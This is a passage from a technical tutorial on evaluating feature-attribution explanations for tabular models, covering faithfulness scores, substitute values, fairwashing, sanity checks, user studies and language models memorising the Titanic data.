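Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation's attributions match the model's behaviour. If the explanation gives age a large attribution, changing the age should move the prediction a lot, and changing a feature with a small attribution should move it little. A tester needs only the model, the case and the attributions to compute these scores, so they can be used on any table, even without a list of correct attributions.

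### Three common scores

Most models can't run with a missing value, so testers "remove" a feature by replacing its value with a substitute. Below, f(x) is the model's output for the case x, and f(x without S) is its output after the tester replaces the values of the features in the set S.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, removes many sets of features, all of the same size. For each set it records the drop in the output and the sum of the attributions, and the score is the correlation between the two:

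faithfulness correlation = Corr over S of [ f(x) − f(x without S), Σ φⱼ for j in S ]

A score of 1 means that the drops rise in a straight line with the summed attributions.

A deletion curve removes the features one after another, starting with the largest attribution, and never puts any back. If the ranking is good, the output falls early. With d features, the average height of the curve is:

deletion score = (1/d) × Σ f(x without the top k features), for k = 1 to d

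In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measure faithfulness with a score called selectivity, where lower is better. They had to convert each table row into an image-like array because the toolkit they chose, Quantus, computes selectivity for images.

The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, changes only the k features with the largest attributions and ignores the direction of the movement:

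PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |, where x′ differs from x only in the top k features

Higher is better. Its counterpart, PGU, changes the remaining features instead, and there a small gap is better.

### One boy, two charts and three substitutes

Suppose a model with three features gives these survival probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| | First class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
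| Baby boy, age 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Man of 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Girl of 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Woman of 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The case is the 8-year-old boy in first class. Chart A gives +0.30 to age, +0.15 to class and −0.05 to sex. Chart B gives +0.05 to age, +0.20 to class and −0.35 to sex. Främling's Shapley values and LIME differed in roughly the same way on Johnny D, with age as the longest bar for one method and sex for the other.

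If the substitute values come from a 30-year-old man in third class, replacing the boy's age lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.30. Replacing only his class gives a drop of 0.20. Replacing his sex changes nothing, because the substitute is also male. These drops have a correlation of 0.99 with Chart A's attributions and 0.83 with Chart B's.

The deletion curve removes features in order of bar length, longest first. For Chart A, the order is age, class, sex, and the output goes to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.17. For Chart B, the order is sex, class, age, and the output goes to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, an average of 0.37. With k = 1, the prediction gap is 0.30 for Chart A, whose top feature is age, and 0 for Chart B, whose top feature is sex. Chart A does better on all three scores.

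The table repeats the calculation with two other substitutes. Each cell gives Chart A's score and then Chart B's.

| Substitute | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Deletion score (low is good) | Prediction gap, k = 1 (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 30, third class | 0.99, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.37 | 0.30, 0 |
| Baby boy, third class | −0.11, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.05, 0 |
| Woman of 30, third class | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.28, 0.63 | 0.30, 0.35 |

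Changing the substitute age from 30 to 0 lowers Chart A's correlation from 0.99 to −0.11, even though the model, the boy and the chart stay the same. A baby's predicted chance of survival is close to an eight-year-old's, so substituting 0 barely changes the prediction. Substituting the most common value causes a similar problem for sex. Nearly four in five people aboard the Titanic were male, so a male passenger's sex stays the same and the test cannot confirm or refute what a chart claims about it.

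When the woman is the substitute, the scores also disagree. Switching the boy's sex raises the output by 0.35. Chart B does better on the prediction gap because the change is large, but Chart A does much better on the deletion score, where a rise counts as a failure.

A correlation over three points is also unreliable. Titanic's seven features give 35 sets of three, and Cars' six features give 20. That is still few, but a tester can try every set instead of sampling.

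### Passengers who could not exist

The substitutes above all produce believable passengers, but values drawn at random from the real data often don't. About 40% of the people in the DALEX list are crew, so drawing a new class at random often puts the eight-year-old in the deck crew or another crew department. As with what-if plots, the model's output for such a passenger is guesswork, yet it counts as much as any other output in a faithfulness score.

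Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a score should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. They also point to a security problem, which researchers call fairwashing. Someone could build a model that uses sex for every passenger resembling a real one and ignores it for impossible ones. LIME, SHAP and PGI all query the model on artificial passengers, so a chart that wrongly shows the model ignoring sex may also get a good score.

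One remedy is to draw substitute values only from similar passengers. But passengers of the boy's age who also paid 72 pounds were mostly in first class, so his class would rarely change. The model's output would then rarely change either, even if the model relied heavily on class. The score would instead measure whether class adds information to the other features. Conditional Shapley values also draw substitutes from similar cases, whereas interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset.

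Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy, ROAR, in 2019. It removes the features from the training data and trains a new model, so the substitute values used in the test are not new to that model. However, the test then measures the new model rather than the one the chart explains.

Rawal and colleagues' score, AXE, uses real rows from the dataset instead of substitutes. It takes the features a chart ranks highest, finds the rows nearest to the case on those features alone, and averages the model's predictions for those rows. The chart scores well if this average matches the model's prediction for the case. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report that AXE detected fairwashed explanations every time.

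AXE rewards features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them, so on Titanic it could credit fare for the effect of passenger class. It can also be too easy to pass. About 70% of the cars in UCI Cars are unacceptable, so if a chart for an unacceptable car shows only the number of doors, most of the neighbours will also be unacceptable and the chart will usually pass.

Cars has an advantage over Titanic here because its table contains every combination of attribute values. Replacing a value with another from the table always produces a car that is also in the table, so the test never gives a model built for fairwashing impossible cars on which to behave well. The tester can lose this advantage by the way they encode the categories. If three yes-or-no columns represent low, medium and high safety, setting all three to zero creates a car with no safety rating.

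### Joint causes and built-in preferences

Removing features one at a time misses causes that work together. For the car with two seats and low safety, the prediction gap at k = 1 is 0 whichever feature the chart ranks first. At k = 2 with random substitutes, the gap under the reduced rule is 4/9 if the chart ranks seats and safety as the top two features.

Larger sets therefore help, but faithfulness correlation adds up the attributions in each set, and some models' outputs are not sums of separate feature effects. For the logical OR with both inputs at 1, the output drops by 1 when both inputs are removed and by 0 when only one or neither is. No pair of attributions can give sums that correlate above 0.82 with these four drops. A tester who sees 0.82 might blame the explanation method, even though the limit comes from giving each feature a single number.

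Scores can also favour a method whose definition they resemble. A chart that reports the drop from replacing each feature gets a perfect correlation if the correlation is computed by replacing one feature at a time with the same substitutes. Rawal and colleagues say that PGI can be made to match SHAP or LIME exactly by choosing suitable perturbations, which gives the matched method a perfect score.

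When a score resembles one of the methods it evaluates, a good result for that method doesn't support the general claim that it is the most faithful one. The score is still useful if it measures what the user wants to know. For example, someone who wants to know how far the output falls when a feature takes its average value should prefer the method that reports this.

### OpenXAI and BEExAI

Two benchmarks show how much this matters, because they reach nearly opposite verdicts on SHAP.

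*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) set up public leaderboards to replace the small, scattered experiments of earlier work. It compared six explanation methods and random attributions on seven real datasets and one synthetic one, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each. The datasets don't include Titanic or Cars, and the smallest has 768 patients and eight features.

Ranking methods on a leaderboard makes sense only if they are all meant to answer the same question. For the logistic regressions, OpenXAI also treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every case. The table gives some results for the logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features.

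| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random attributions | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients times a common factor, so the gradient's perfect score follows from the definition. SHAP takes roughly the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Gradient times input uses the distance from zero and gets the same score as SHAP. The 0.291 is therefore mostly a result of both methods measuring something other than the coefficients, and is little evidence of how well either method measures what it is meant to.

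PGI probably doesn't provide independent confirmation of the gradient ranking. If the perturbations add noise of the same spread to every feature, a linear model's output changes most for the features with the largest coefficients, so the gradient ranking necessarily scores well. Chen and colleagues, also using a logistic regression, replaced features with their averages instead, which guaranteed that the interventional Shapley ranking would score best.

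Rawal and colleagues also object to the coefficients because using the same answer for every case rewards a method for giving everyone the same explanation, although a local explanation should depend on the case. Scores based on rank and sign also don't distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights of 0.02 and 0.01, since the order and signs are the same.

Agarwal and colleagues took more care with the synthetic data in OpenXAI. A model can predict well while using different features from the labelling rule. To rule this out, they generated independent features in well-separated clusters and proved that an accurate model would have to follow the intended explanation. This guarantee does not extend to OpenXAI's seven real datasets.

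*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) ran a larger comparison on about 50 tabular datasets, with a neural network and a boosted-tree model for each. It used nine scores, six of which measured faithfulness. On four of those six, Shapley value sampling came first for the neural networks in over 59% of datasets, and no other method came first in more than 12%. OpenXAI had earlier found that gradients, SmoothGrad (smoothed gradients) and LIME were the most faithful on average.

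The substitute value may explain much of the difference. BEExAI replaces removed features with zero, and the Shapley sampler in Captum, the library it uses, does the same by default. With that default, the sampler averages the effects of the same replacements that the scores measure. Sithakoul and colleagues choose zero because a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so zeros tend to give a prediction near zero. That reason doesn't apply to boosted trees, which compare inputs with thresholds. The researchers also rescale each feature by its rank in the data, and with the software's usual setting this makes zero the lowest value in the column. On Titanic, a removed age would become a baby's age, as in the second row of the worked example. The researchers say measuring the effect of the substitute needs further research.

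BEExAI also scores random attributions, which is a useful check. If they score as well as real ones, the score is worthless for that model. Removing an important feature from a classifier's input should lower the probability of the predicted class. In regression, removing one can raise or lower a predicted price, so BEExAI ignores the direction of the change.

Faithfulness scores can rank methods differently even on one dataset and one network. In BEExAI's detailed results for a table of diamond prices, saliency, which reports the slope of the output, had by far the worst faithfulness correlation, at 0.302 compared with 0.884 for Shapley sampling. But it had the best infidelity, which measures the squared error in predicting changes in the output, at 0.098 compared with 0.102. The gap in infidelity is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that saliency is better,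 but a user who looked only at infidelity would miss saliency's poor correlation.

### Why the scores disagree

Faithfulness scores also disagree outside BEExAI. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular scores correlate only weakly and that the method ranked highest by one score often comes last on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends using several scores and reporting where they differ. *NObSP* (2026) does something similar, on the grounds that no single score is neutral between types of attribution.

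In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove the disagreement between faithfulness scores. They put ten scores into a common notation and prove that one explanation can be best on all ten. The proof assumes that some explanation has the best possible correlation for every choice of feature sets.

That assumption fails for the invented boy. If we use the woman of 30 as the substitute and ignore the direction of the changes, replacing sex alone moves the prediction by 0.35 and replacing class alone moves it by 0.20, so the best chart for single features must rank sex above class. Replacing age and class together moves it by 0.50, and replacing age and sex together moves it by 0.30. The best chart for these pairs must therefore rank class above sex, so no chart can be best for both the single features and the pairs.

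Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce explanations and reported that it had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks. They trained it to maximise a faithfulness correlation, using examples they had filtered with the same ten scores they used to evaluate it. This shows that a method can learn to do well on these scores, so there is reason for caution in treating a high score as proof of a good explanation.

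Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that disagreement is to be expected, and they offer a way of locating it. They describe any score of this type by three choices:

- comparisons: which altered versions of the case the tester tries, and how often;
- assessment: what counts as a good response from the model to each one;
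- aggregation: how the tester combines the assessments, for instance as a mean or a correlation.

In the worked example, replacing the 30-year-old man with a baby changes the comparisons. If one score counts a rise in the output as movement and another counts it as failure, the two differ in assessment. Faithfulness correlation and the deletion score differ in all three choices.

They reconstruct eight existing scores in this form and sort them into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions predict the changes in the output. PGI, deletion-type scores and comprehensiveness test whether the output changes when the tester alters the features that the explanation identifies as important. PGU, sufficiency and insertion test whether the output stays about the same when the tester keeps those features and alters or removes the rest.

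Two scores are non-equivalent, in their definition, if there is some model and some case for which the scores prefer opposite explanations. They prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a single example. If R is the set of features that an explanation names, then:

- infidelity = average of [ Σ φⱼIⱼ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]², where I is the change the tester makes;
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept), where low is good;
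- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), where high is good.

The example has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three charts, each listing its top two features.

| Chart's top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
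| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different chart first. The chart naming features 1 and 2 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only those two features leaves an output of 1, so they are far from sufficient. Restoring a feature never lowers the output in this example, so the conflict doesn't depend on unusual model behavior. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but results such as those for the diamond prices are better evidence of how often they do.

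Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People might have conflicting ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second. All eight scores test a claim about the model against its outputs, but the same chart can be interpreted as different claims. A long bar for age could mean that the prediction depends on age, that age is enough to support the prediction, or that changing age would change the prediction by a certain amount.

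This is convincing for the eight scores, but partly because of how they were chosen. The framework admits only scores that compare the model's output for the case with its outputs for altered cases, so it leaves out ROAR. The dispute over impossible passengers is also harder to fit in, because Rawal and colleagues deny that the model's response to a child in the deck crew is evidence about faithfulness at all. That looks more like a disagreement about the concept than about its details.

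They recommend choosing a score that suits the explanation's use instead of looking for the best score. The tester should base the choice on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and should publish the choice with the reasons. This goes further than reporting several scores, which leaves the user with no way to weigh the disagreements between them.

Shanklin and colleagues try this out on the notices US lenders must send rejected applicants, which state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values. Their method divides the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among groups of features, and the notice names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking the possible notices by a form of faithfulness correlation,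 and ask whether the law and the purpose of the notices justify ranking them this way.

They find fairly clear support for a reference applicant near the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow that choice, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

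It is unclear how best to rank features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 when both are present but not at all separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would suggest checking it. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it gives both problems a score of zero when either is enough for the full penalty, as with the car's two faults.

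The same reasoning can narrow the choice of substitute on Titanic. If a chart is meant to explain why the boy's chance of survival is better than a typical adult's, a 30-year-old man is a reasonable substitute, but a baby is not. If it is meant to show which change would have helped the boy most, the tester should try every value he could realistically have had, including being female but excluding being deck crew.

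## Judging explanations by whether they match an analyst's intuition

An analyst can judge whether a chart makes sense without choosing a substitute value, which a faithfulness score requires. A different substitute value can reverse the ranking of two charts. Most readers of a Titanic chart already judge it by whether it makes sense, and published claims that one method over-emphasises age and another over-emphasises sex rely partly on the same kind of judgement.

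Judging an explanation by an analyst's intuition can confuse two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a second program is trained on reasons that people wrote, then writes a reason for each of the model's predictions. These reasons tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to the model's calculations.

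They worry most when the explanation has consequences. A judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. An obviously bad explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject using correct answers supplied by people in these tests, since a model's mistakes need explaining too, and a person's idea of what the model should do doesn't show why it did something else.

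Their first reason is overstated for small tables. Someone who can't follow hundreds of trees can still draw Johnny D's what-if plot for age and compare it with his chart. This comparison relies on the model's outputs, and intuition only suggests where to look.

### The argument from intuition

On the Titanic, the argument for using intuition runs as follows:

1. The analyst knows what drove survival.
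2. The model has learned it.
3. Therefore, a good explanation of the model will show it.

Testers usually apply the argument in reverse. The chart shows what the analyst expected, so they conclude that the explanation method is good.

The first premise is partly true. The familiar story of who survived the Titanic describes groups fairly well, but more than a fifth of the people aboard were exceptions to "females live, males die". The story also gives no clear prediction for some groups, such as women in third class, 46% of whom survived. If a model gives one of these women a 45% chance of survival, an analyst can't easily say which features should have long bars in the explanation or which way the bars should point.

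For Cars, the analyst can look up the rule that determines the verdict, so the first premise holds without intuition. General knowledge about cars might be misleading. Under the rule, a low price never makes up for poor safety, though a buyer might expect it to.

The second premise can fail even when the model predicts well. The names in Kaggle's Titanic file include titles such as Mr, Mrs, Miss and Master, which was used for boys. Suppose someone trains a model on these titles along with the usual features, but a mistake in preparing the data has scrambled the sex column. The model can still predict about as well as before, because a title nearly always indicates the passenger's sex. If the model has learned to ignore the scrambled column, a faithful explanation shows a long bar for title and no bar for sex. Under CIU, sex has no importance because changing its value doesn't change the output.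 Its Shapley value is zero in both the interventional and conditional versions, since the scrambled column carries no information about anything else.

An analyst who expects sex to rank as the most important feature would reject this chart and prefer an unfaithful one that gave sex a long bar. In doing so, the analyst would also discard the best clue that something had gone wrong with the data.

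A milder version of the problem can arise without any mistake. If the sex column is intact and the passengers' titles are also included, the trees can split on either feature, and the importance may be divided between them. The bar for sex then shrinks, and an analyst who didn't think about the titles could easily blame the explanation method.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption may not hold for Titanic, where passengers' names include titles such as Mr and Mrs. A model that uses these titles and a model that uses the sex column could make nearly identical predictions for the real passengers, but they need different explanations. Their predictions differ clearly only for records that no real passenger had, such as a woman with the title Mr. An evaluator who tests only realistic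 passengers will therefore find it hard to tell the models apart.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it assumes that a good explanation identifies whatever drives the outcome. Each method measures something more specific. For instance, Johnny D's Shapley value for being male is small, even though the random forest would predict a much higher chance of survival for a girl whose other details matched his.

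### How little a pass shows

Even if the model has learned the familiar pattern and the chart puts sex at the top, this is weak evidence for the method, because a bad method would probably do the same. Sex alone predicts nearly 78% of the outcomes, so almost anything that tracks the labels will pick it out. A list of survival rates by sex, class and age would also match the analyst's intuition, without using a model.

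Suppose a good method passes the intuition test 95% of the time and a poor method passes 90% of the time. If a method is equally likely to be good or poor before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 51%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90). The table compares this result with two harder tests, and all the rates are invented.

| Good methods that pass | Poor methods that pass | Probability that the method is good after a pass | Probability after a failure |
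|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Published demonstrations mostly report passes, but in the first row a failure is more informative than a pass, even though a third of the methods that fail are still good.

Repeating the test on other familiar datasets doesn't help much. Ten passes in a row would raise the probability to only 63%, even if the results were independent. They probably aren't, because a method that follows the labels will pass on every dataset with one dominant, well-known feature.

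A harder test would use cases where guessing from the column labels gives the wrong answer. On the Titanic, sex made much less difference to survival among children than among adults. If querying the model confirms that it learned this difference, a chart that gives sex less weight for a boy than for a man is better evidence of a faithful explanation than one that merely puts sex first.

### Shuffling the labels

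*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a direct test of whether an explanation depends on the model. The paper studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. People had often judged these maps by how sensible they looked. But an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture, produces images very similar to some saliency maps without using a trained model or training data.

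Adebayo and colleagues suggest two checks. In the first, the tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and explains the same case again. In the second, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a new model on them, and compares its explanations with the original ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on them), but it does no better than guessing on new images. If the explanations stay the same, they can't be describing what the original model learned. In their example, a model is trained on medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, and explanations that stay the same can't be explaining the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

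Plain gradient maps changed in both checks, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same maps when the weights were random. Its maps changed after training on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and could easily have been mistaken for real explanations.

Maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, looked much the same after the model's weights were randomized, but the signs of their attributions changed so much that the rank correlation with the original maps dropped to about zero. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, so the shape of the input stays visible in the map regardless of what the model has learned. Similarly, on tabular data, Shapley values for a linear model grow with each feature's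 distance from its average, so a Titanic passenger who paid 512 pounds could get a long bar for fare even if the model's weight for fare were random.

The experiments used only images, but Adebayo and colleagues say that the checks apply to any explanation method. The second check is easy to run on a table. Randomly shuffling the outcomes in the Board of Trade data would usually shrink the 52-point gap in survival between females and males to less than 5 points. A forest trained on the shuffled outcomes would gain little from splitting on sex and would probably make most of its splits on age and fare, which have many distinct values. If an explanation of this forest still shows that being female greatly improved a passenger's chances, that result does not come from the forest.

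LIME, Shapley values and CIU should all easily pass a check of whether explanations change when the labels are shuffled, because they calculate their attributions from the model's outputs. The check is therefore most useful for catching software errors and explanations that draw on the original labels or on general knowledge. It can't show that an explanation is accurate. Främling's Shapley values for Johnny D have the wrong total, but they would almost certainly pass.

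*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights check depends on the images, so a failure also needs careful interpretation. If a picture contains only one object, a map for any model is likely to highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check because its maps highlighted the object that mattered to each model.

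The same idea works for tables and is more demanding than shuffling. A tester could train two models on the same passengers, one with a working sex column and the other with titles and a scrambled sex column. A good method should show a long bar for sex in the first model and for title in the second. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Asking whether the chart looks right can refute an explanation only when the chart looks strange, and even a poor method rarely produces a strange chart on the Titanic data.

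### What a surprising explanation can reveal

Intuition is better used to find faults in models. The best-known example comes from Rich Caruana's work on predicting deaths from pneumonia. Models trained on hospital records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, but doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the people most at risk.

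It took medical knowledge to recognize that the asthma rule was dangerous, since no score based on the model's outputs would have shown it. The doctors found a fault in the model, which the explanation had described correctly. Someone grading explanations by plausibility would have given this one a low score and preferred one that hid the problem.

A surprising chart can mean that the model, the explanation or the analyst is wrong. Telling these apart requires checking the explanation against the model. In the asthma case, people could read the rule in the model. With a black box, a tester can change the asthma entry from no to yes for a few patients and see whether the predicted risk falls. If it does, the explanation was right about the direction, and the analyst should investigate the model or the data. If it doesn't, the explanation is the most likely source of the error, though the prediction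 could also stay the same if another feature is enough to produce it.

The same applies to the scrambled sex column. An analyst who sees no bar for sex should be surprised, and the surprise is useful if it leads them to check the column.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Plausibility also matters because a faithful explanation is of little help if the people using it can't understand it. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether they understand it. Asking them to predict what the model will do is better, because their predictions can be checked against its output. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

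Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks, one that classified movie reviews and one that predicted from the Adult data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, the students saw a case and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output after a change to the case, first without an explanation and then with one.

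Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the model was right in half of them. This would be essential on the Titanic dataset. If a model is right 81% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations but knows which passengers survived would predict the model's output correctly 81% of the time. With balanced cases, that person would score 50%.

On the Adult data, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 71% of the time without explanations. The table shows how much each type of explanation added to that figure, and how the students rated it from 1 to 7 for showing why the system "thought what it did".

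| Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Margin of error (95%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | ±8.8 | 5.36 |
| Decision Boundary: the changes that would flip the prediction | +5.3 | ±10.1 | 4.61 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | +5.0 | ±8.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | +1.7 | ±10.1 | 4.20 |
| Composite: all four combined | +0.3 | ±10.3 | 5.10 |

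On the tabular data, only LIME's improvement was statistically significant, and on the movie reviews no method's was. Even LIME's result is uncertain, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, and a p-value of 0.014 would not pass a strict correction for ten comparisons. Each combination of method and data also had only a few participants. Besides LIME's weights, the students saw the intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output, which is more than most bar charts show.

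The ratings are more relevant to the argument from intuition. Students gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, but it hardly improved their predictions. In the counterfactual test on the Adult data, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. This doesn't prove there is no relationship, as Hase and Bansal note, but it does mean that a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation helped.

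They also checked whether the students preferred explanations of correct predictions. On the Adult data, the average rating was 5.09 when the model was right and 4.64 when it was wrong, which was not a significant difference. However, they had told the students to ignore whether the prediction was correct. Readers of a Titanic chart get no such instruction, and they usually have a firm opinion about who should have survived.

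Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that even experts tend to trust the faithfulness of explanations too much.

An explanation that improves users' performance isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model works. This objection applies most strongly to studies that measure how well people do a task with a model's help. It applies less to Hase and Bansal's design, because the students had to predict the model's output on cases other than the ones explained.

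### Tables that language models already know

Large language models now write explanations of other models' predictions and sometimes grade such explanations. Some have memorised the Titanic dataset, so they may have even stronger priors about it than a human analyst.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized tabular datasets. They showed each model several consecutive rows from a random place in a dataset's file and asked for the next row, word for word. On Kaggle's Titanic file, GPT-4 got 222 of 250 rows exactly right and GPT-3.5 got 194. Given a passenger's row with the name hidden, GPT-4 supplied the correct name 236 times out of 250. On Spaceship Titanic, a fictional dataset that Kaggle released in 2022, neither model got any rows exactly right.

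They then asked the models to predict survival from 20 example passengers, and changed the way they presented the data:

| Presentation of the Titanic data | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaggle's file | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Digits slightly changed, names and identifiers replaced | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Columns also renamed and numbers rounded | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Column names removed and all values turned into rescaled numbers | 0.61 | 0.65 |

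Logistic regression reached 0.79 and boosted trees 0.80. GPT-4 reached 0.96 with the original names, but did about as well as the ordinary methods once the names were changed. Its score fell again, from 0.80 to 0.65, when it could no longer tell which column was sex and which was class. Bordt and colleagues interpret this kind of drop as evidence that the models rely on general knowledge about the world. A language model can therefore predict survival from both its memory of individual passengers and the general expectation that women and the rich survived. Altering the rows removes most of the help from memory but leaves the general expectation.

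Both of these models are old, and results for other models vary. Bordt and colleagues tested five open models and found that four could continue the opening rows of the Titanic file, but only Gemma 2 clearly completed rows from random places. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) reports that six open-weight models each got between 0 and 12 of 250 Titanic rows correct on the row test.

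Silvestri and colleagues consider exact recall too crude a test, because earlier exposure to a dataset can improve a model's performance even if the model can't reproduce the data. They instead use multiple-choice questions, such as which of five rows really occurs in the data, and repeat them on altered copies of the table. They report contamination, meaning useful earlier exposure, in four of eight popular datasets. They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table, which is a low threshold. A model might do that on some questions just by using the fact that most people aboard the Titanic were men. They accept that beating random guessing is weaker evidence than also beating baselines based on how often each value occurs.

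Researchers who evaluate language models on tables don't always check whether the model has already seen the data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that used public datasets and found no contamination analysis in any of them. One of the five, on the UniPredict system, used 169 Kaggle datasets, including Titanic.

### Language models as explainers and graders

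A language model trained on text about the Titanic can write a plausible explanation of a classifier's survival prediction without any information about the classifier. If the classifier has learned the usual pattern, much of the explanation will be true. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes the same problem in question answering. If a model usually gives correct answers, an explainer with knowledge of the subject but no information about the model can still help people predict its answers. The benchmark is designed to limit this by testing on questions that differ systematically from the ones it uses for explanation.

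Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how well an explainer can do on familiar tables using general knowledge. They used boosted-tree classifiers for diabetes, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data) and German credit. A language-model evaluator read each explanation and used it to make five predictions about how the classifier's output would move after a change to the case. The score is roughly the share of predictions that matched the classifier's actual behaviour, so guessing gives about 0.5.

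A language model that had no explanation tools and never queried the classifier scored 0.74, the highest of the six systems. Kim and colleagues' own system, FAX, scored 0.70. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims, changes the inputs to test whether the classifier behaves as each claim implies, and removes the claims that fail. On these three tables, the tests gave FAX no advantage over the language model.

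Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the number of prior crimes, and the loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71. The language model without tools did worse than before, but the paper reports its score inconsistently. It is 0.68 in the text and 0.60 in the tables, while the three scores in the detailed table average 0.63. In that table, the model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on COMPAS but rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on diabetes. General knowledge about the remaining features may still have been a good guide to the diabetes classifier.

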